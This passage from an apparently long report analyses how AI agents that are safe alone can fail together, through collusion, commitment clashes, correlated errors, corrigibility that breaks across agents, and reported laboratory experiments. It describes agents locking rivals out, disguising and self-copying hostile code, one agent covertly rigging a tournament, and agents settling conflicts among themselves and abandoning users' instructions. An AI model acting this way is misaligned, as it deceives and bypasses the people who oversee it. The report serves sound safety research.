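These decisions mostly concern models in training or awaiting release. Pausing those models does not reduce the number of agents already in use or how often they interact.

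### Costs that fall on others

Firms that buy agents can adopt too many even if they are not racing one another. Suppose 21 firms share a market, and each can adopt an agent that earns it 10 but costs each of the other 20 firms 1, perhaps by flooding their staff with automated offers. A firm is 10 better off adopting than not, whatever the others do, so every firm adopts. Each then gains 10 from its own agent and loses 20 to the other firms' agents, for a net loss of 10.

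| Firms that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each other firm | Total for all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| 11 | 0 | −11 | −110 |
| 21 | −10 | – | −210 |

The market's total falls from the first adoption onward, because each agent earns 10 and causes 20 in damage. But the first adopters make money, and at every stage adopters do better than firms that don't adopt. A survey comparing the two groups would make the agents look like a good investment even though they make the market poorer.

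The incentive is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with more players. It arises whenever part of the harm from an agent falls on others, but whether firms end up worse off overall depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. If each agent gained its owner 10 and each of the 20 other firms lost only 0.4, the agent's total damage would be 8, and every firm would end up 2 better off after universal adoption. Nobody has measured these quantities for interacting agents, so the example offers a possible explanation for over-adoption but is not evidence that it is happening.

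Some of the harm does fall on outsiders, however. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Developers also endanger one another in Gan's model, where each laboratory ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. He compares this with the contest for commercial leadership as a cause of the extra risk from racing instead of following a common rule. The contest explains about 65% of that extra risk when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and about 44% when it is 25%. Ignoring the danger to others explains the rest. These shares depend on his assumptions.

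### Agents that belong to someone else

Even a developer with no rivals and full liability would find interactions hard to test. The agents its product will meet belong to other companies, which may not share the agents' instructions, tools or memory, and some of those agents do not exist yet. Testing even known products against each other quickly becomes a large job, since the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A new version of one agent makes the test results for 29 of those pairs out of date.

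Anthropic's experiments on groups of agents used its own Claude models. The company acknowledged this limit, since deployed agents will presumably not all be Claudes and will behave more variedly than its test groups did. It concludes that people will learn what makes interactions go well either deliberately and early or, by default, in production, and it would prefer to learn early.

Technical difficulty explains only part of the gap. Developers cannot test against agents that nobody has built, but they can use existing benchmarks, run copies of their own model together and buy access to many rival products. Anderson nevertheless found hardly any group tests in system cards. When a developer could run a test but does not, or runs it and keeps the result private, there must be another reason, and competition and cost-shifting are both plausible. Technical difficulty matters most for what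 would remain unknown even if every developer were willing to test.

### Military pressure

Governments can face stronger pressure than companies, because losing a war may be worse than losing a market. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that wars other than those between great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could lead armed forces to put AI into command, logistics and intelligence before it is ready. Delay is dangerous in wartime, so commanders have a reason to accept less safety work if it makes a system slower or less autonomous. Long wars can also leave a state short of administrators and push it to use AI in their place.

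The researchers also give reasons to expect caution. Commanders may avoid new and unpredictable systems because a failure in battle can be devastating, and safer systems may perform almost as well. The researchers are also unsure whether war adds much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI developers would create anyway. They call this part of their work speculative and do not estimate the risk.

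Kempkey and colleagues describe Ukrainian units in which one operator picks a target and a group of drones then coordinate the strike among themselves, the first known routine use of such swarms in combat. War has brought these swarms into regular use, but nobody has yet observed a swarm in operation that selects and attacks targets without human input.

If several armed forces and their backers all deploy AI in a war zone, interactions between their systems can cause failures even when each system works as intended. Investigators may be unable to reach the site or agree on whose system was responsible. A system that operates alone on a narrow task avoids most of these problems.

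Whether racing is rational is as disputed for states as it is for companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, since the risk of an uncontrolled AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. It assumes that a government chooses between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government that believed the risk was far smaller, or that losing the race would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, could reasonably choose to race.

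### Why adoption may be slower and safer than this

The cost-shifting example leaves out legal liability. If each firm had to compensate the others in full, adopting an agent would earn it 10 and cost it 20, so no firm would adopt. Liability for anything over half the damage would be enough to make adoption a loss. Ordinary contract and negligence claims might impose that much liability when one firm's agent plainly causes the harm. They would work less well when the harm arises from an exchange between two agents and each owner can blame the other.

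Reputation can also restrain a racing developer. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a firm has skipped precautions and refuse its products. Suppose a firm that skips them is 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival and so gets 60% of the market instead of half. Ignoring the cost of the precautions, the firm does better to take them once the chance of being found out exceeds one in six. Investors also may not punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its training delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

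But carelessness is exposed only if someone looks for it, and customers cannot punish a developer for omitting group tests if developers hardly ever publish them. Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, said that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. If he is right, carelessness is much less likely to ruin an AI developer than an airline.

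Poor performance may hold back adoption more than law or reputation does. When Anthropic had teams of agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, the results were consistently bad, and a firm has little reason to deploy a team like that. But unreliability mainly delays systems that people design as groups. The purchasing agent and the sales agent in the valve negotiation can each be worth buying individually, and they can then meet without anyone having planned it.

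### Learning from use

Some defenders of early deployment accept that the risks are poorly understood but argue that complete understanding requires evidence that only deployment can produce. A laboratory can't reproduce the variety of other people's agents or the odd requests of real customers, and it can't fully reproduce how people behave when their own money is at stake. If agents will interact eventually, it may be better for them to start while they are few and weak, when a mistake means a lost order.

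The argument for learning through deployment is strongest when failures are small, reversible and recorded. A firm will learn something each month if it lets its agent negotiate orders below a spending limit, keeps the messages and reviews the failures. Without records, it will learn little from any number of negotiations. The argument is weaker when failures are correlated, because thousands of agents built on the same model may make their first serious mistake together, before anyone has seen a smaller failure. It is also weaker when people come to depend on a system. Kempkey and colleagues worry that early military deployments could become part of the infrastructure and be hard to reverse by the time a fault appears.

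In Gan's model, delay reduces danger only because people learn about safety as time passes. Without that learning, a slower pace would just prolong exposure to risky systems. If people can learn how agents interact only by watching them in use, keeping agents out of use would waste much of the time gained. Slowing the development of more capable models would still allow this learning, because researchers could study the interactions of agents already on the market.

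## Theory: why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Researchers can predict some harmful interactions before any agents interact, by making assumptions about each agent's goals, knowledge and abilities and deriving what follows. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, but harm can follow from ordinary ones. It can arise among agents that earn money for their owners, stick to their demands, make a mistake one time in a hundred, or ask permission when they are unsure.

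### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose several sellers offer identical goods, have the same costs and set their prices simultaneously each month. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie share the market equally. If the sellers competed for only one month, the price would fall to cost, because at any higher price one of them could take the whole market by charging slightly less.

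Sellers' incentives change when they compete every month. Suppose the market yields a total profit of 120 a month at the monopoly price, the price a single seller would choose. Each seller's program charges that price as long as everyone else has done so. If any seller undercuts it, all the programs price at cost from then on. The programs don't communicate and their owners have no agreement, so the price holds only if no seller would gain by departing from the rule.

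Whether a seller does better by sharing the profit or by undercutting depends on how much weight it gives to next month's profit. A weight of 0.9 means that 100 next month is worth 90 now, perhaps because the seller is impatient or because the market may not last. With n sellers and a weight of w, sharing a monthly profit of 120 for ever is worth (120/n)/(1 − w) to each seller. Undercutting brings in almost 120 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if w is at least 1 − 1/n. The 120 cancels out, so this threshold doesn't depend on how much profit there is to share.

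| Sellers | Monthly share | Value of sharing at weight 0.6 | At weight 0.8 | At weight 0.9 | Lowest weight that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 15 | 37.5 | 75 | 150 | 0.875 |

Three sellers who give the next period's profit a weight of 0.8 relative to the current period's will hold the monopoly price, since each earns 200 over time by holding it and only 120 by undercutting the others. Eight sellers with the same weight will not, because each gets a smaller share of the monopoly profit but could still win the whole market by undercutting.

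Fast repricing weakens the protection that a crowded market gives customers. If sellers value next year's profit at 95% of this year's and change prices once a year, up to 20 of them can sustain the monopoly price. If they change prices daily, an undercutter gets only one day of extra sales before its rivals respond. Sellers then value the next day's profit at about 99.986% of today's, so up to roughly 7,100 of them can sustain the monopoly price.

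But rivals must notice the price cut. If a secret discount takes five months to discover, the required weight rises to 0.92 for three sellers and 0.97 for eight. A known closing date also breaks the arrangement. Everyone undercuts in the last month because there is no future profit to lose. That leaves nothing to protect in the month before, so everyone undercuts then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

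Programs could arrive at such prices without doing this calculation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how this might happen in an energy market. One trader's program tries a slightly higher price. A rival's program, which tracks the first, learns that it earns more by following the increase than by keeping its price low. The first program then learns from its data that the increase was profitable, and it tries another.

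Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents can each satisfy alignment criteria on their own and still converge on collusion that audits of single agents miss. The pricing game suggests why. A program tested against recorded prices will undercut them and look competitive because recorded prices cannot retaliate, but it may keep prices high against rivals that respond.

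### Conflict from commitment

Two agents have 100 to divide. Each makes a final demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. If both demand 60, they get nothing, although they could have had 50 each.

| | Second agent demands 40 | Second agent demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
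| **First agent demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

In this negotiation, an agent's best move depends on what the other does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better. An agent that sees a fixed demand of 60 does better to settle for 40, so an agent that commits first, and visibly, gets the larger share. Both agents therefore have a reason to commit quickly, and if both do so before either sees the other's demand, the negotiation fails.

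Agents can clash even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of money, and each demands 60 a third of the time and 40 otherwise. Demanding 60 succeeds two-thirds of the time, so it earns 40 on average, the same as demanding 40. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium, yet both demand 60 and clash in one meeting out of nine. Splitting the money equally is also an equilibrium, so agents that shared a convention of equal division could avoid these clashes.

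Clashes are more likely when agents can commit faster than they can read each other's messages. If each agent commits at a random moment in the first ten seconds and needs one second to register the other's commitment, there is a 19% chance that both commit before either registers the other's commitment. If they commit within the first two seconds instead, the chance is 75%. Faster communication would offset this. But a firm can also commit its agent days before the talks by instructing it never to accept less than 60, and the other side may not learn of the instruction until the talks have failed.

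Private information can ruin a deal even when only one side makes demands. Suppose two agents are dividing a deal worth 100, and the first makes a single final demand. The second agent's firm has an alternative offer that the first agent cannot see, worth 10 with a probability of 80% and 45 with a probability of 20%. A demand for 55 leaves 45, which the second agent will accept in either case. A demand for 90 leaves only 10, so it succeeds 80% of the time and earns 72 on average. The first agent therefore does better to demand 90, even though one time in five it loses a deal that could have benefited both firms.

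The second agent cannot solve this by announcing that its alternative is worth 45, because it would gain from saying so even if the alternative were worth 10. Giving the first agent proof it could verify would help. Letting the first agent lower its demand after a refusal would also help, but a binding commitment prevents that.

### Correlated failure

Collusion and conflict depend on incentives, but agents can also fail together when they have no incentives at stake and never communicate. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a mistake on 1% of occasions. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 agents err on a typical occasion, and fewer than one occasion in 500 has more than 20 errors. If the agents are identical and all face the same situation, all 1,000 err together on 1% of occasions and none errs on the rest. The average is 10 errors per occasion in both cases, so a test that measures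 only the average error rate cannot distinguish them.

Most real groups will fall in between. The table shows how the number of errors varies around 10 as the correlation between any two agents' errors rises from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation between two agents' errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
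| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.01 would look negligible in a study of two agents, but among 1,000 it more than triples the variation.

Whether correlation between errors matters depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If each error costs an owner $100, the total expected cost is the same at every level of correlation, though the total becomes less predictable as correlation rises. But suppose the agents control home batteries, and the power grid can cope with at most 50 of them switching off at once. Independent errors will practically never exceed that limit, whereas identical agents, which err together, will exceed it on 1% of occasions.

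Correlated errors also make it less useful for one agent to review another's work. Suppose each agent misses one problem in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss a problem once in 10,000 cases. If the reviewer is a copy that makes the same errors, the rate stays at one in 100. Anderson therefore recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents always differ from the models it monitors, and ideally come from another model family.

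Anderson describes two ways in which agents that normally behave well could go wrong together. A bad idea can spread through their messages, or many agents can meet the same trigger in a place they all use, such as a company's code. Both can happen without any model having a hidden goal that it pursues everywhere, so a developer cannot rule them out by showing that its model has no such goal. The size of the risk is unclear. He cites one 2026 study that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to mitigate for now, though he suspects that researchers have trouble simulating it realistically.

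### Feedback and the Fraunhofer taxonomy

Agents built by different firms can also end up acting alike because they react to one another. Darius and colleagues describe how this could happen in electricity trading. A favourable forecast leads several trading programs to buy, which raises the price a little. Programs that follow trends respond by buying too. Trade publications then report the price rise, which improves the mood that the first programs were measuring and starts another round of buying.

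The outcome depends on how large a further rise each price rise causes. Suppose a first purchase raises the price by 1%. If each rise causes another half its size, the price settles 2% higher. If each is nine-tenths of the one before, it settles 10% higher. If each is 1.1 times the one before, the price is up by about 16% after ten rounds and is still accelerating. A modest change in how programs respond can therefore turn a small disturbance into a runaway one. Programs that sell when prices look too high weaken the loop, and Darius and colleagues count them as a stabilising force.

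The researchers collected such patterns from earlier studies and from two scenarios of their own, one about a power grid run partly by AI agents and one about welfare administration. They sorted 17 risks into seven categories.

| Category | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 | Agents that cannot communicate well enough get in each other's way |
| Start-up | 1 | An early mistake spreads and shapes later decisions |
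| Limit | 4 | Agents gradually settle into a harmful pattern, such as herding |
| Exit | 1 | Some agents come to distrust the system and leave, which can make it collapse |
| Coalition-building | 3 | A group of agents keeps prices high |
| Resource management | 2 | Agents exhaust a resource that they all need |
| Complexification | 3 | Individually safe agents form an unsafe system |

The welfare scenario shows a slower loop than the trading one. An agency's program labels some applicants "high-risk", and other departments start using the label. Those applicants face more document requests and inspections, so fewer of them apply. The system then treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, and the budget shrinks. It is reasonable to cut a budget when applications fall and to avoid an office that treats you with suspicion, but together these responses leave people without help.

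Darius and colleagues describe the taxonomy as exploratory and incomplete. They do not estimate probabilities, and they leave prevention to later work. Both scenarios assume agents that are more capable and more widespread than those grids and welfare offices use today. The taxonomy's categories are a useful checklist for someone designing a system of agents. They also add to the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list, for instance by treating the departure of agents as a danger.

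The last example in the table is non-compositional safety, which means that a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. Darius and colleagues cite earlier work by Rushby, who traced unsafe behaviour in systems of safe parts to two sources. The parts may interact in a way nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known connection.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

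*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept human correction, can be non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together. The proof builds on an older model of one agent and one human overseer. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer to either approve the action or switch the agent off. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative.

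Waiting for the overseer is useful because the overseer knows how good the action is and will usually block a bad one. The drawback is that the overseer makes errors. In Agrawal and colleagues' examples, the overseer approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. An agent should therefore wait when it is unsure and decide for itself when it is confident. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it waits whenever the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5.

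With two agents, the researchers call each one individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. They call the pair corrigible if both waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no equilibrium has an agent that prefers acting or switching off to waiting. The model rests on several assumptions:

- The agents choose at the same moment and cannot communicate.
- They answer to one overseer, who knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly.
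- They receive the same real payoff, but may have different beliefs about what it will be.
- Those beliefs are fixed, and each agent knows the other's.

The proof depends on how much value an agent's action adds, given what the other agent does. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, each action adds the same amount whether or not the other agent acts. The other agent's contribution then cancels out of the comparison between waiting and acting, so any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together. If the actions affect each other's value, the amount each one adds depends on what the other agent does, and an agent that was unsure enough to wait may become confident enough to act.

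Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. Each agent expects the firm to gain 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and to lose 0.48 if only the other's does. With the other agent switched off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each is individually corrigible. The table shows each agent's estimate of the firm's gain when neither is switched off, with the first agent's estimate first.

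| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents plan to wait, the first can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. The second then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The first still prefers launching, at −0.10, to waiting, at −0.18. Both agents therefore bypass the manager and expect worse results than if both had waited. An agent that waits risks the manager mistakenly running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent considers harmful.

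Agrawal and colleagues call the case in which corrigibility survives "knife-edge" because a slight departure from simple addition breaks the general guarantee. Such a departure need not change every agent's behaviour, however. In one of their examples, running both actions together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 then stops waiting if the other agent acts, because 0.55 is above the limit of 0.5. An agent that expects 0.3 still waits. Among agents that would wait when alone, the bonus changes the behaviour only of those whose estimates are above 0.35.

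The advertising failure is less sensitive to the exact payoffs. With other values in Agrawal and colleagues' formula, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to launch whenever each expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and correspondingly less than −0.3 from the other's. The researchers report similar failures with many other ways of combining payoffs, but the published paper plots only the 40/60 split.

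Rival owners can produce the same problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system does better by acting only if it puts the chance of the other acting above two-thirds. If both systems are that suspicious of each other, both act, and each nation gets 3 instead of 6.

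Safety also depends on how reliable the overseer is. In the two-agent model, if the overseer knew the true values and never erred, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studies an agent that defends against an attacker and can ask a human for instructions. The defender is typically more likely to ask when it is less certain which game it is playing, but it never has an incentive to ask a human who reliably picks the worst option.

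Even the single-agent result is fragile. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related model, in which an agent learns what a human wants while trying to help. It finds that the agent can stop being corrigible after minor changes to the assumptions that the game happens only once, the human is rational and human feedback is free. A group of agents may therefore fail because of a weakness each agent already had, and a more realistic test of a single agent could reveal it.

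### From possibility to likelihood

These results prove that certain failures can happen, but a sceptic can fairly reply that almost anything can happen in a suitable model. In the pricing game, for example, sellers who care enough about the future to sustain the monopoly price can also sustain every price between that and cost, because the same comparison applies to each one. The theory therefore rules out very little in such a market, and the number of sellers and their patience are not enough to predict what customers will pay.

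Language models also differ from the rational players of game theory. They may not compare expected payoffs, and a change of wording can alter what they do. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which larger models made more consistent choices and came closer to the standard theory of rational choice. But consistent preferences do not guarantee equilibrium play, which also requires an agent to anticipate what others will do. One of those studies found that GPT-4o, now an old model, discounted the future steeply at first and then more slowly, whereas the discount in the pricing game is the same every month.

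This objection affects some results more than others. The correlated-failure calculation doesn't assume rationality, and a feedback loop needs only programs that respond to one another. Programs can learn to collude by trial and error if they keep whatever earned the most, though some learning rules never settle on an equilibrium. The objection matters more for the corrigibility result. An agent trained to ask permission as a fixed habit would wait in every cell of the advertising table, and so would an agent whose software blocks any launch without the manager's approval. The result applies to agents that can go ahead without approval and have a reason to do so.

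Measurements could considerably narrow the range of possible outcomes. For pricing programs, it would help to measure how often they change prices, how quickly they detect a rival's cut and how they respond. An experimenter can force one program to cut its price for a single round. If the others retaliate and later return to the high price, they are behaving much as the theory of collusion predicts. If they ignore the cut, something other than the threat of retaliation is keeping prices up.

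In test negotiations, the experimenter knows both sides' limits and can count how often talks fail when a deal was possible. The experimenter could separate the effects of commitment and private information by varying how early the agents can bind themselves and whether they can prove claims about their alternatives. To measure feedback, the experimenter would estimate how much further buying a given price rise causes.

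Correlated errors are much harder to detect in a pair of agents than in a large group. Two independent agents that each err 1% of the time will err together about once in 10,000 trials, and a correlation of 0.01 raises this only to about twice. Detecting the difference would take tens of thousands of trials. With a large group, testers can run all the agents through the same situations and check whether their errors cluster. These must be situations that the agents would share in use, because a test that gives each agent a different task could miss the correlation entirely.

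To test corrigibility, researchers could give an agent the same decision with a second agent switched off, waiting or already acting, and record how often the first agent asks for approval. They would need to vary how much each agent's action affects the value of the other's, since the theory predicts that this frequency won't change when the values add up.

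## Laboratory experiments with groups of language-model agents

Theory shows that agents that are safe alone can fail together, but it does not show whether today's language models do. Researchers have begun to test this by putting several models in one controlled setting and recording how they behave. Anthropic published a varied set of such experiments on 13 August 2026. Most of the groups consisted of copies of a single Claude model, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find but makes the groups more uniform than those that would form when different firms' agents interact.

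### Agents with contradictory instructions

In one experiment, three copies of a model had four hours to rewrite the same program in three different languages. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and recorded how each run ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some runs reached none of these outcomes.

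With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, whereas dozens of runs with the two 4.6 models remained unresolved.

Besides locking accounts and shutting down rival processes, the agents disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's, and some of the hostile code could copy itself. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything, and they had no sure way of knowing that they were facing copies of themselves. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", and weighed this against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

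In the runs that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many left apologies in the shared files, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider other agents' aims, and that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they seldom considered them.

A truce at the end of a run can hide earlier damage. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a company's live server, the lockout might have interrupted service before it was reversed.

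Agents can also reach a truce without consulting their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament that the best-performing programming language would win. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the other two agents conceded, abandoning their users' instructions. The settlement was peaceful, but the agents had decided among themselves which instruction to carry out, when a person could have resolved the contradiction with one message.

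TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* correctly describes the agents as deliberately set up to conflict, although Anthropic based the task on behaviour it had seen in real use. The percentages therefore indicate what may happen once agents have contradictory orders, not how often firms give such orders. Because all 120 runs repeated one task, they cannot show whether the same model would make peace in a different task.

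### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also block each other's work without trying to. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent may gain a little by sending requests more often than its rivals, but if they all do it, the queue stops working for everyone.

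Agents might avoid this by using a shared forum to agree on a fair way to take turns, but Anthropic cautions that success would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Agents can also use a communication channel to collude, as the sellers in the pricing game did when they agreed on minimum prices through a private one.

Copies of a model make similar choices even when they have a wide range of options. When 30 agents came online together to start a software project, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", so 153 of the 435 possible pairs (35%) matched. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in another group could build anything impressive and talk to one another about it. They mostly built one of two kinds of program,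 and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Sharing a name or a story title does no harm, but if this uniformity extended to mistakes, even a small fraction of it would matter in a large group, as the correlated-failure calculation showed. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

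### Pooling information and spotting lies

A group can also fail because the information it needs is spread among its members. Suppose four agents are choosing between two valve suppliers. All of them know the same two points in favour of supplier A, and each knows one point in favour of supplier B that the others don't. Each agent sees A ahead by two to one, but together they have four points for B and two for A. If the points are equally important, the group should choose B, but it will do so only if the agents share what they alone know and take each other's points seriously. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task.

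Anthropic ran 400 tasks of this kind for each model, in which groups of four agents discussed a hiring, investment or property decision and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if all four agents had voted for the result of a single coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could interpret the evidence but failed to bring it together in groups.

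People make the same mistake in such tasks and tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The scores also come from cases designed so that the shared facts support the wrong answer. In ordinary decisions, a group that follows its shared facts will often be right. The weakness matters most when only one agent knows a decisive fact, such as a safety fault in an inspection report that no other agent has read.

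Another experiment tested agents' ability to doubt what others say. One agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

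Making agents more sceptical of everyone would help them against the liar but hurt them in the hidden-profile task, where they need to believe one agent over an apparent consensus. Anthropic points out that people decide whom to trust with the help of institutions as well as good judgement. For instance, concern for reputation discourages lying, and courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case. An agent that meets a stranger's agent only once can't rely on either safeguard.

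### Building software together

The computer-game project tested how well larger groups coordinate when each agent's work depends on the others'. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours. It tried three sets of instructions. The first only told the agents to form teams, the second named the teams to form, and the third put a single agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference. The games didn't run at a playable speed, and their controls were impossible to understand.

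As teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents grew, less of what they wrote ended up in the finished program, because their changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. A manager who looked only at the number of completed changes would therefore miss that most of the newer models had avoided working together.

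In a separate Anthropic project to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of unrelated tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, a single large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Adding agents helps little when they all work on the same problem in the same way.

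Groups did better at finding security flaws, where an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects, share ideas on a forum and review one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token. But about half of the group's flaws were in areas the independent agents had not been told to search, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when those flaws are excluded.

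Anderson argues that coordination would help more in a real attack than in this search, because many agents can act before defenders respond and can combine discoveries from different parts of a system. If he is right, a test that compares flaws found per token will underestimate what a group can do.

### Organisations of agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that agents in a firm often didn't catch one another's lapses, even though such agents may have a common purpose and an organisation chart. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, so the study is not independent of the company, but they also tested two OpenAI models and used human raters to check their scoring.

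Researchers compared single agents with organisations of agents on 12 tasks in which doing well for the business could mean treating people badly. Ten were consulting projects inspired by US enforcement cases. One project was to find ways to increase a regional bank's profits. Regulators said Countrywide Financial had pursued that goal through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the researchers made false articles attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

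In the software tasks, the researchers measured ethics by the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. For the consulting projects, a language model graded each proposal against standards adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher or lower an organisation scored than a single agent using the same model.

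| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Some of the gap in the consulting projects arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, 78% of the Opus 4.1 gap remained. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also rated the single agents higher on ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38. These raters were not ethics specialists, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's.

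The transcripts suggest two explanations. The first is that a manager agent split the work into narrow tasks, and the agents that received them tended to ignore considerations the task description left out. An agent working out financial projections, for instance, seldom asked whether the plan was fair, whereas a single agent had to deal with the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. The second is that single agents usually gave the news program fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while organisations almost never did.

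The agents that did object had little effect. In the consulting projects, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so those willing to continue produced the final proposal. In the software projects, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent approved a plan to maximise false articles although it had written a more balanced program itself. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap. Adding reviewers may therefore do little unless they have the information and authority to stop a plan.

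The gap changed little across 90 arrangements that differed in size, from 3 to 16 agents, and in who could contact whom, but it depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared for two of the three kinds of task. No consistent gap appeared with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already had low ethics scores, or with GPT-5-mini, which often failed to send emails in the right format. The study shows that organisations can behave worse than their members, but not that they generally do.

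### How bad behaviour spreads

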